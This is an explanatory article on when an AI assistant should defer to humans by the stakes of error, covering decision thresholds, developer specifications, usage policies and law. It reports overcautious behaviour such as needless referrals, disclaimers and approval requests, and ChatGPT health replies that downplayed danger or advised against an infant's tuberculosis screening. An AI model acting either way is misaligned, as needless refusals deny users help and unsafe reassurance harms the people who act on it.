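# Thresholds based on consequences for when an AI assistant should defer to a human

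## What it means to defer by consequence

An AI assistant defers when it hands a decision to a human instead of, for example, answering a medical question or sending an email itself. It might defer because the topic is sensitive, because it is unsure of the answer, or because a mistake could seriously harm whoever acts on the answer. An assistant defers by consequence when it bases the decision on how much harm a mistake would do. To do this it needs a threshold, which is the probability of a mistake at which deferring becomes better than answering. The threshold depends on how much someone stands to lose.

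The idea predates language models by decades. Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Accepting the first requires much more confidence, although the statistical reasoning is the same in both cases.

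### Who takes over

Deferral comes in two forms, which involve different people. In a referral, the assistant tells the user to see a professional, such as a doctor or structural engineer, or to call an emergency service. These people are outside the conversation, the user has to contact them, and the assistant usually never learns what happened next.

An assistant escalates when, during a task, it passes a pending decision to the person it works for. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models this as a choice between two costs. A person delegates a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether to approve a loan. The assistant makes a prediction, estimates its chance of being right, and then either acts on the prediction or hands the decision back. Acting wrongly incurs an error cost, while handing the decision back incurs a labour cost, which is the person's time and effort. The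 person is a supervisor, who for a personal assistant is normally the user.

Not every request to a supervisor is about consequences. A missing password, for example, just blocks the work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, lists what they ask people for: missing information, credentials, approval of an irreversible action, a ruling where two policies conflict, a physical task, or responsibility for a judgment the system cannot make. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents should check with their users, separates requests for information from requests for permission. An agent asks "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?" to learn a fact, and "May I permanently delete this file?" to get permission, which it may need even when it knows every fact.

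Deferral also has a looser sense, in which the human is the user and no outsider or delegated task is involved. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which scores how well assistants support people's control over their own lives, has a category named "Defer Important Decisions". Its rubric deducts eight points if the assistant makes the decision or pushes hard for one option, and two if it fails to say that the decision is the user's. The assistant defers in these cases because the user has the right to choose, even though the user may well know less than the assistant does.

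What a hand-over can achieve depends on who receives it. Suppose an agent is about to book a demolition crew to remove a wall and stops to ask the homeowner for approval. The homeowner can give consent, but the agent would have to consult an engineer to learn whether the wall holds up the house.

### Three questions that pull the triggers apart

Topic, confidence and consequence often point the same way, which makes it easy to treat them as one thing. Three questions separate them.

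Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether to take ibuprofen with food. If the assistant deferred on every medical question, it would send the person to a pharmacist. But it knows the standard advice, and a healthy adult who gets this wrong risks an upset stomach.

Suppose a user asks whether they can knock out a wall to widen a room. Most lists of sensitive topics don't include home renovation, and the assistant may be fairly sure of its answer, since many interior walls aren't load-bearing and this one sounds like one of them. But if the assistant is wrong, the floor above could collapse.

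The last is an obscure trivia question, such as who refereed a minor football match in 1931. The model's answer would be close to a guess, but nothing depends on whether it is right.

| Question | Topic as trigger | Confidence as trigger | Consequence as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with food? | Defer | Answer | Answer |
| Can this wall come out? | Answer | Answer, if fairly sure | Defer |
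| Who refereed the match? | Answer | Defer | Answer, marked as a guess |

The table could give the impression that a consequence rule ignores confidence. It doesn't: the stakes settle how much confidence is enough. If the homeowner has the engineer's drawings and they mark the wall as a partition, the chance of a mistake drops a long way, and answering may become reasonable even though a collapse would be exactly as bad as before. (The arithmetic comes under "How the costs of error set a threshold".)

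Practical designs tend to combine confidence triggers with consequence triggers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its estimated probability of success is below a fixed threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. The rule is only partly based on consequences, because the probability threshold is the same whether the agent is renaming a file or writing to a client. An irreversible action, however, goes to a human no matter how confident the agent is. One advantage of the rule is that reversibility and price are much easier to check than a model's estimate of its own accuracy.

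Topic and wording are even easier to check, and they work as rough stand-ins for stakes. Pochampally wrote a set of scenarios to show where wording fails as a stand-in, pairing each of the phrases "permanently delete" and "remove" with both a disposable cache file and a document named thesis_final.docx. "Remove" sounds milder, but removing the thesis could be a disaster, while permanently deleting the cache file loses nothing anyone wants.

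### What the stakes consist of

Stakes are how much someone loses by acting on a wrong answer. Regulators of medical software have defined them in more detail than most. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, sorts software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output influences what happens next. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. It is non-serious if the condition progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration reproduces the resulting grid in *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*. In a critical situation, software that treats or diagnoses is in category IV, the highest, while software that only informs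 is in category II.

Consequence includes reversibility as well as severity, the more obvious component. In one of Pochampally's examples, a user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder", and the agent can either move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it can be restored for 30 days, or delete it permanently. If removing the thumbnail is a mistake, the user loses the same file either way but can recover it only from the Trash.

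IMDRF points out that a fast-moving condition can leave little time to reflect on the software's output, so the user is more likely to miss a wrong answer. Urgency also affects which kind of deferral is useful. The homeowner can wait two weeks for an engineer with almost no harm, but a person with signs of a stroke needs an ambulance. Advising that person to book an appointment could do as much damage as a wrong answer.

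It also matters who bears the harm. Someone who asks about ibuprofen usually plans to take it themselves, while a collapsing floor can hurt anyone in the house. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied real ChatGPT histories donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In one, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed. People can accept a risk for themselves in a way they can't for a baby. Questions asked on someone else's behalf were a small share of the total, but in Nigeria about 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependent, compared with 1% of men's.

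All of this assumes that somebody acts on the answer. A novelist who asks about the wall for a scene in a book has nothing to lose. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) defines advice as safe to the degree that it is safe for an individual user "when acted upon". How often people do act on advice is less clear. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT-5.5, to another person, or to nobody, then decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Neither kind of advice changed what they did with the money. This is evidence against assuming that users do what a chatbot tells them, but people already have views about charitable giving, whereas someone about to knock down a wall is missing a fact. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that after a week of asking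 chatbots for advice, participants were more comfortable taking questions to the chatbot than to friends, acquaintances or subject-matter experts. Feeling more comfortable doesn't mean they will act on the answers, but it gives some reason to doubt that an expert will catch a mistake.

Under a note in IMDRF's scheme, a "serious" situation should count as "critical" if lay users rely on the software without support from specialists. By that reasoning, the stakes are higher for a public chatbot than for a hospital tool that gives the same information to a nurse.

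### The same words from different people

Stakes depend on the asker's situation as well as on the question. The same question about whether to take ibuprofen with food has higher stakes when the asker has a stomach ulcer or is on blood thinners, because ibuprofen can then cause serious bleeding. That person needs to know whether to take it at all.

Kempermann and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had professionals in those fields write profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI judge then rated each answer on a seven-point safety scale, once without the user's profile and once with it. Adding the profile lowered the score from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users. For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed the same or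 rose slightly, so the rating without a profile was, if anything, too strict. Including up to five facts about the user in the question did not eliminate the difference between the two ratings.

That study used invented profiles, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a similar pattern among real users. They rescored 5,657 health conversations using a profile drawn from each person's earlier chats. With the profile added, about a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk, while only 6% to 10% of those first rated high-risk moved down. Fitness advice, which a topic list would be unlikely to flag, changed most, with its high-risk share rising by 26 to 30 percentage points. Both studies relied on an AI judge, and neither observed whether anyone came to harm, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.

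An assistant that knows about the ulcer from an earlier conversation can take it into account. Otherwise, it can ask, or it can answer that the medicine is fine with food unless the user has had an ulcer or takes blood thinners, in which case they should check with a pharmacist first.

### Two ways to be wrong

A deferral policy can fail by missing a case that needed a human or by deferring unnecessarily. In medicine, the corresponding errors are under-triage, which is advice to seek less urgent care than the reference standard calls for, and over-triage, which is advice to seek more urgent care. These terms cover how urgent a referral is as well as whether one was made. For example, advising a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within two days is under-triage even though it is a referral.

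When an agent defers needlessly, it interrupts the user for no good reason. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of people and agents working together, scores each request for authorization from 0 to 2. Requests about high-stakes or irreversible actions tend to score 2, while requests about something trivial, or something the user has already confirmed, score 0. Over-asking wastes time and can also lead to missed cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many prompts start to click approve by reflex, so the human check stops working.

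Hindsight is a poor guide to which deferrals were needless. If the engineer finds that the wall isn't load-bearing, the visit changed nothing, but it was probably worth the fee given what anyone knew beforehand. A fair judgment of a deferral policy has to consider all similar cases.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separates the factual question of how likely an emergency is from the value judgment of how to weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary deferral. Two clinicians can agree on the probability and still give different advice because one minds a missed emergency more. The usual summary of this judgment is the cost ratio, which is the harm of a missed case divided by the harm of an unnecessary deferral. Yamin and colleagues see no universally correct value for it. Staff in a crowded city emergency department and an anxious parent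 may reasonably want different ratios.

An assistant that states a probability and leaves the user to weigh the consequences is still choosing what to do, because its reply either urges the user to call an engineer or doesn't. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* (Henschen, 2021) defends a similar division of labor in science, based on Richard Jeffrey's objection to Rudner that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Rudner's reply was that settling on a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about how strong the evidence is. Whoever is right about science, Jeffrey's objection has less force for an assistant, which has to decide what to urge. Yamin and colleagues argue that a model giving triage advice applies some trade-off between the errors even when nobody has stated how bad each error would be.

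### Deferring without refusing

Deferring doesn't require the assistant to stay silent. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, and allows for partial abstention, where a reply mixes an answer with a refusal. The forms it lists include a cautious answer with a disclaimer, which a model gives because it perceives a risk, and a refusal for lack of knowledge. Deferral overlaps with abstention but isn't the same. An assistant that only says "I can't help with that" has refused without handing the decision to anyone. An assistant can also answer at length and defer to a human on the one point that matters.

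A good reply about the wall would explain that the direction of the floor joists and whatever stands directly above the wall give clues about whether it is load-bearing, that these clues can mislead, and that an engineer can usually find out in one visit. The homeowner would then understand why the visit is worth paying for. The reply should also tell the homeowner not to cut anything before the visit.

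Leaving the information out can also cause harm. IMDRF's later guidance, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), counts absent and delayed information as sources of harm alongside wrong information. In the ChatGPT histories, the more visible failure was too little caution. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 128 high-risk conversations closely, and in 56 of them ChatGPT either answered beyond its scope without sending the user to a professional or played down how serious the situation was.

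When an assistant combines information with a referral, the user may take the information and skip the referral. Where minutes count, the assistant should probably give the emergency number before the explanation.

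## What developers' rules and laws use as the trigger

Behaviour specifications, usage policies and laws govern when an assistant's work has to go to a human. A behaviour specification sets out how a developer's models should act, including when they should send someone to a doctor or stop and ask. A usage policy binds the developer's customers, such as a company that builds a health app on the model. Laws can bind both developers and their customers. Any of these rules may require a human to be involved without requiring the assistant to defer. For example, a health app can meet a rule on medical advice by having a doctor check the replies before they go out.

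Developers have largely had to choose their own triggers. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on writing behaviour specifications.

### OpenAI's instructions to its models

OpenAI reorganised its specification in October 2026, but the worked examples in the version from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), show where the triggers lie. The section "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" uses a consequence trigger, since the model should avoid advice that "if improper could result in immediate physical harm to an individual". If a user smells gas in the kitchen, the model should suggest leaving and calling the emergency services or the gas company. OpenAI's example of a violation is a reply that has the user unplug the stove and perhaps go down to the basement to turn off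 the main valve.

In two further examples, the trigger depends on the severity of the possible harm. A user on a video call asks how to use a chainsaw for the first time, and the approved reply includes the sentence "I recommend consulting professional guidance to ensure you handle this tool safely." When another user asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly, the same sentence, given as the whole reply, is a violation because it "refuses to be helpful". The model should instead point out the user's loose grip and suggest a video on knife handling.

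The rule also has a threshold, though not a numerical one. OpenAI says the model should wait for "sufficient signal that danger is imminent". For example, if someone on camera walks away from a lit stove, the model should keep quiet until black smoke starts coming from the pan, and then speak up.

A separate rule in the same document is triggered by topic. On "sensitive or important topics (e.g., legal, medical, and financial matters)", the model should give information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals, and it should add a short disclaimer, a recommendation to see a professional, or both. The ibuprofen question would therefore get at least a disclaimer. It might not get a referral, because the model should recommend a professional only "when appropriate", which depends partly on severity. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The approved reply explains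 the usual cause, a brief drop in blood pressure, and recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe, or if the user has a condition that could explain it.

OpenAI gave the two rules different authority. The harm rule, which is based on consequences, was "root", the highest level, which neither developers nor users can override. The topic rule was a developer-level default, so a company building a tool for tax lawyers could switch it off.

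For agents, the 2025 text relied mostly on whether an action could be undone. The model should minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones". If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from newsletters, it should offer to archive the emails instead and show the user the list of newsletters first. Where the user's goals are unclear, the agent should minimise the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding, so it could guess which font to use but would have to ask about a deletion. OpenAI also wanted the user and the agent to agree on limits, such as a $4,000 budget for a business trip, before a long task. The limits should not be so tight that they cause approval fatigue.

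### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version of the Spec rests on five values, one of which is minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The boundaries are fixed in advance, but the model must judge consequences case by case.

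The clearest new rule on deferral, in OpenAI's Model Spec, uses all three triggers. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action is costly. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays a user's bills automatically should check with the user before paying a bill whose bank details have changed. The topic is the same as for any other bill, and the amount may be too, but the new account number makes fraud more likely, and money sent to a fraudster can be hard to recover.

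In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that OpenAI had moved the section on side effects from root level to user level. Users can explicitly override user-level rules, so a user could tell the agent to stop asking about deletions. Mowshowitz regretted the change but also reported an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do.

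The new version also leaves the choice with the user, even when the stakes are high enough to justify a warning. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out what they might regret, but it should not treat its guess about their eventual view as their decision.

All of this describes intended behaviour. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's own caution that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

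### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment than OpenAI's document does. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as rules of action and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic still fixes a few behaviours that businesses deploying Claude can't turn off. For example, Claude should point users to emergency services, or give basic safety information, when someone's life is at risk. The trigger is a possible harm, whatever the topic. If a supermarket limits Claude to recipes and a customer writes that a toddler has just swallowed drain cleaner, Claude should still tell them to get emergency help.

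The constitution gives qualitative guidance on when agents should pause for a human. Waiting can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as making its choices easy to reverse. Anthropic says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

### Rules for the companies that build on the models

Usage policies rely more on topic. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, 2026, prohibit building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". This duty applies to whoever offers the tool and doesn't require the model itself to do anything.

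An earlier, broader version barred customers from using the service for "provision of tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. Rumours spread online in autumn 2025 that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* found no such change and noted that older policies contained similar warnings. The present wording refers to tools for "others", which makes it clearer that people can ask about their own symptoms.

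Whether work requires a licence is a rough guide to how much harm a mistake could do. Governments license doctors and structural engineers because their mistakes can kill, so an app that assessed individual homeowners' walls might well fall under OpenAI's rule, even though few lists of sensitive topics include building work. But many American states also license hairdressers, whose work carries lower stakes. The rule may also reflect the developer's legal exposure as much as the user's. Bloomberg Government describes such terms as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to shift liability to users.

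OpenAI's other rule of this kind combines a test of consequences with a list of areas. Customers may not use its services for "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The action must materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. OpenAI lists twelve sensitive areas, including medicine, housing, credit and migration. An insurer that lets an agent reject claims needs a human to review the rejections. An agent that only corrects spelling in the insurer's letters also works in a listed area, but it doesn't need this review because nothing important depends on its corrections. The list begins with "such as", so a dangerous action outside the twelve areas could also count.

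Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* similarly bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk domains, such as employment and healthcare, unless a human supervises them.

Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, lists subjects including law, healthcare, insurance and finance. When a business uses Claude to advise consumers on any of them, a qualified professional must review the output before consumers see it, and the business must disclose that it uses AI. The healthcare entry excludes wellness advice on matters such as sleep, nutrition and exercise, so a meal planner doesn't need professional review. However, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that adding users' profiles increased risk the most for fitness advice.

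### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The essential services area includes systems that sort emergency calls or triage emergency patients. A general chatbot asked about a wall is probably not on the list, because its developer didn't build it for any of those uses.

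Article 6 then adds an exemption based on consequences. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers, for example, software that does a narrow procedural task, such as sorting job applications by date, or that prepares material for a human to assess. It never covers a system that profiles individuals. A company that relies on the exemption must document why.

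Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it runs. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. None of this requires the system to hand a particular case over to a person. A triage tool could comply without ever flagging a patient as too risky for it to judge, as long as a nurse can overrule it.

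These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. To offer one, an operator must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and must publish the protocol on its website. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line if they express "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The law's purpose is to save lives, but the trigger is what the user expresses, and the operator does not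 have to estimate how likely the user is to act.

OpenAI's 2025 text went further on this point, applying its rule whenever context "strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's safety or life". In one of its examples, a user writes that they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy a rope. The message doesn't mention suicide, but under the rule the model should still respond to the danger.

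| Rule | Trigger | Who must do what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, imminent harm (2025) | Consequence | The model warns the user or refers them |
| OpenAI, regulated advice (2025) | Topic, then severity | The model informs, with a disclaimer or referral |
| OpenAI, use of context (2026), as in KIberblick | Confidence, topic or consequence | The model states its assumption or asks the user |
| Anthropic, risk to life | Consequence | Claude gives emergency or safety information |
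| OpenAI, licensed advice | Topic | The tool's maker involves a professional |
| OpenAI, high-stakes actions | Topic and consequence | The customer has a human review the action |
| Anthropic, high-risk uses | Topic | A professional reviews the advice first |
| EU AI Act | Topic, with an exemption by consequence | The provider makes human oversight possible |
| California SB 243 | The user's words | The operator refers the user to a crisis line |

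### The argument over topic lists

The main advantage of a topic list is that people can predict how it will apply. OpenAI says it writes default instructions for this reason, because deriving behaviour from general principles on the fly, though possible in theory, is impractical and makes a model less predictable. An app maker who reads that legal advice needs a lawyer's involvement can hire one. If the rule instead required a lawyer whenever a mistake would be serious enough, the app maker would first have to decide which mistakes qualify. Topic boundaries can be unclear too, though. Someone has to decide whether a question about running with a sore knee calls for medical or wellness advice, and the risk often lies in such borderline cases.

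Lists are also easier to audit. An inspector can pull a thousand conversations about medicines and count how many mention a pharmacist, without estimating the chance of harm. But the count measures only compliance, so an assistant could score perfectly by adding the same sentence about pharmacists to every reply, even when a user needed an ambulance.

Consequence rules are easier to manipulate than topic rules because they depend on facts about the user's situation, which users can lie about. Someone who wants a quick answer can claim that an engineer has already looked at the wall. That claim makes less difference under a topic rule, because the question is still about a wall. Preventing this kind of manipulation matters a great deal when a developer is trying to stop people building weapons, but less for deferral, because the person who lies to avoid a referral is usually the one it would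 have helped. The exceptions are cases where someone else bears the harm, like the infant exposed to tuberculosis.

The case against lists is that they catch the trivial ibuprofen question and miss the dangerous one about the wall. Catching a trivial question adds only a line of text to the answer, but training a model to respond this way may have wider effects. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where that doesn't serve the person. It suggests, as a hypothesis about how training generalises, that the model might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Developers can add missing subjects to a list, but only after somebody has noticed the gap, which is too late if a floor has already collapsed.

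A general harm rule can fill some of the gaps. OpenAI's 2025 wording would probably have covered the wall case, since cutting out a load-bearing wall can injure someone immediately. It would not have covered a user who asks whether it is safe to wipe an old hard drive that holds the only copies of their family photographs. Losing the photographs would be permanent, but the harm isn't physical, and the question isn't legal, medical or financial.

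Case-by-case judgment could handle the hard drive, but it depends on how well the model judges. Developers try to teach this partly through examples, and Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new ones have overdetermined answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. Case-by-case judgment also leaves decisions about values to the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends a chain of command for instructions by arguing that, if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies, on a smaller scale, to a model that decides how much risk a homeowner should accept.

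Anthropic's constitution bases the choice between rules and judgment on consequences. It generally favors judgment, but uses firm rules where errors would be so harmful that predictability becomes critical, where a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

This helps explain why so many of the rules are mixed. Legislators and developers usually put a subject on a list because mistakes in it tend to be serious, so the list is an advance judgment about the stakes of a whole category. The AI Act makes this explicit in Article 7, which lets the European Commission add uses to Annex III. The criteria the Commission must weigh include how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and how easily anyone could correct or reverse the outcome. Article 6 narrows the list by exempting systems that deal with a serious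 subject but have little influence on decisions. OpenAI's usage policy does the same by requiring that an action "materially affect" someone.

Such a mixture still doesn't set a numerical threshold. "Materially", "credible" and "when appropriate" all mark a point at which the risk becomes large enough for a human to step in, but the model, the company or a court has to decide where that point is.

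## How the costs of error set a threshold

Laws and developers' rules leave the threshold open, but decision theory offers a way to calculate it. Each option, acting or deferring to a human, has an expected cost, which is the sum of the costs of everything that could go wrong, each multiplied by its probability. The assistant should choose the option with the lower expected cost. The threshold is the probability at which the two expected costs are equal.

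### Referring a possible emergency

Suppose a user describes chest pain, and an assistant has to decide whether to send them to an emergency department. The probability of an emergency is p. Failing to refer a user who has an emergency is a false negative, with cost C_FN. Referring a user who doesn't have one is a false positive, with cost C_FP.

Not referring goes wrong only when there is an emergency, so its average cost is p × C_FN. Referring goes wrong only when there isn't one, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The assistant should refer when

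p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP.

Moving every term that contains p to the left gives p × (C_FN + C_FP) > C_FP. Dividing by the sum of the costs then gives the rule that Yamin and colleagues apply to triage:

refer when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless trip, the cost ratio is 10 and the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose eleven users each have a 1/11 chance of an emergency, and one of them has one. Referring all eleven causes ten needless trips. Referring none of them misses one emergency, which is as bad as ten needless trips, so the two policies are equally bad.

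The threshold is 50% if a missed heart attack is as bad as a needless trip, and about 1% if it is 100 times as bad. Only this ratio matters, because doubling both costs doesn't change the threshold. People can therefore set the threshold by saying how many needless trips they would accept to avoid one missed heart attack, without valuing either error on its own.

Doctors have a version of this rule. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces it to 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the "therapeutic threshold", the probability of disease at which a doctor with no further tests available should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone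 who doesn't. This is the triage rule with B in place of C_FN and H in place of C_FP.

Pauker and Kassirer define B as the difference that treatment makes to a sick patient, which can be much smaller than the total harm of the disease. Likewise, the harm of missing an emergency is only the harm that a referral would have prevented. Missing a burst appendix does great harm because surgeons can treat it. A bruised rib hurts for weeks, but missing it does little harm because it heals at much the same speed whether or not a doctor sees it that night.

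### Escalating a task

For an agent that is partway through a task, it is easier to work with the probability that its decision is right, so p now stands for that. Let L be the loss if the agent acts and is wrong, and c the cost of the supervisor's time. Acting costs (1 − p) × L on average, and escalating costs c. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that the agent should escalate when c < (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to

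escalate when p < 1 − c/L.

If a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, so the agent should act only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. If an escalation costs more than a wrong action (c > L), the threshold falls below zero and the agent should never escalate.

At the same ratio of 4, the assistant should refer under the triage formula once the chance of an emergency passes 1/5, whereas the agent can accept a 1/4 chance of error. The thresholds differ because the agent's rule includes the cost of the supervisor's time on every escalation, even those that catch a mistake, while the triage rule counts the cost of a trip only if the trip was needless. When a trip catches a heart attack, C_FN already measures the patient's benefit from going minus the inconvenience.

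The two rules give the same threshold when costs are measured the same way. With L = 4 and c = 1, an escalation that catches a mistake saves 4 but uses up 1, for a net benefit of 3. Putting a ratio of 3 into the triage formula gives 1/4. At high ratios, the thresholds are nearly equal even without this adjustment. A ratio of 100 gives 1/100 under one rule and 1/101 under the other.

The escalation rule is also old. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) studied pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version of the problem, in which the best system abstains whenever the expected cost of classifying exceeds the cost of rejecting. An agent that escalates does the same, except that a person then handles the rejected case.

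Realistic costs can raise or lower the threshold a lot. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, a human review cost about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error. Under the escalation rule, a model with those costs should act unless its chance of being right is below 36%, so it would sometimes act on a decision that was more likely wrong than right.

The threshold can also depend on which answer the model is about to give. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. Its main scenario, described as illustrative, sets the cost of a missed warm day at 100 expert reviews and the cost of a false alarm at three. If the reviewer never errs, a prediction of "safe" should go to the expert once its chance of being wrong passes 1%, while a prediction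 of "too warm" can stand until that chance passes 33%. Similarly, an assistant whose users ask about symptoms needs to be much surer before it tells someone that nothing is wrong than before it tells them to get checked.

### Asking before deciding

The assistant often has a third option, which is to find out more before choosing. Pauker and Kassirer added this option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor who can order a test has two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and run the test and follow its result in between.

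A clarifying question is an assistant's equivalent of a test. For example, it could ask the user with chest pain whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people with an emergency would give a worrying answer, as would 20% of people without one. A missed emergency does 10 units of harm and a needless trip does 1.

If the assistant asks and follows the answer, it misses a tenth of the emergencies, at an average cost of p × 0.1 × 10, or p. It also sends a fifth of the other users on a needless trip, at an average cost of 0.2 × (1 − p). Referring no one costs 10p, so asking costs less when p is above 2.2%. Referring everyone costs 1 − p, so asking costs less when p is below 44%. The assistant should therefore reassure the user below 2.2%, ask between 2.2% and 44%, and refer without asking above 44%. The option of asking replaces the single threshold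 of 9% with a wide range in which asking is best. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formulas, which need only the two costs and the accuracy of the test.

This calculation assumes that asking a question does no harm. de Rooij and colleagues warn that a test with real drawbacks can be the wrong choice even inside the band, and in an emergency a question causes delay. If a delayed referral does a fifth as much harm as a missed emergency, the upper threshold in the example drops from 44% to 22%. Delay does more harm than that when there are signs of a stroke, so the band in which asking is the right choice may almost disappear.

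Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that Pauker and Kassirer's formulas lead doctors to test too little, because they treat every test result as positive or negative when many tests give a graded result. A user's reply to a question is usually graded too. "It aches a bit when I lift my arm" is more informative than a yes or a no, so the range in which an assistant should ask is probably wider than the formulas suggest.

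Software designers took up the idea in the 1990s. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment without asking, depending on that probability and the costs of a wrong guess.

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the decision. For the homeowner who wants to remove a wall, the answer to "Do you have the engineer's drawings?" could change it, because drawings that mark the wall as a partition could make an engineer's visit unnecessary. The answer to "How old is the house?" probably wouldn't, since the assistant would recommend an engineer whatever its age.

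### When the human can be wrong too

The escalation rule assumes that the human always gets it right. To relax this, let q be the probability that the human is right. Deferring now costs c for the hand-over plus (1 − q) × L for the human's own mistakes. Answering still costs (1 − p) × L. Deferring is cheaper when

c + (1 − q) × L < (1 − p) × L,

which simplifies to

defer when p < q − c/L.

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives this rule for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one, and the algebra is the same when a person takes over. If q = 1, the rule reduces to the escalation rule. It is equivalent to (q − p) × L > c, so the gain in accuracy multiplied by the stakes must exceed the cost of the hand-over.

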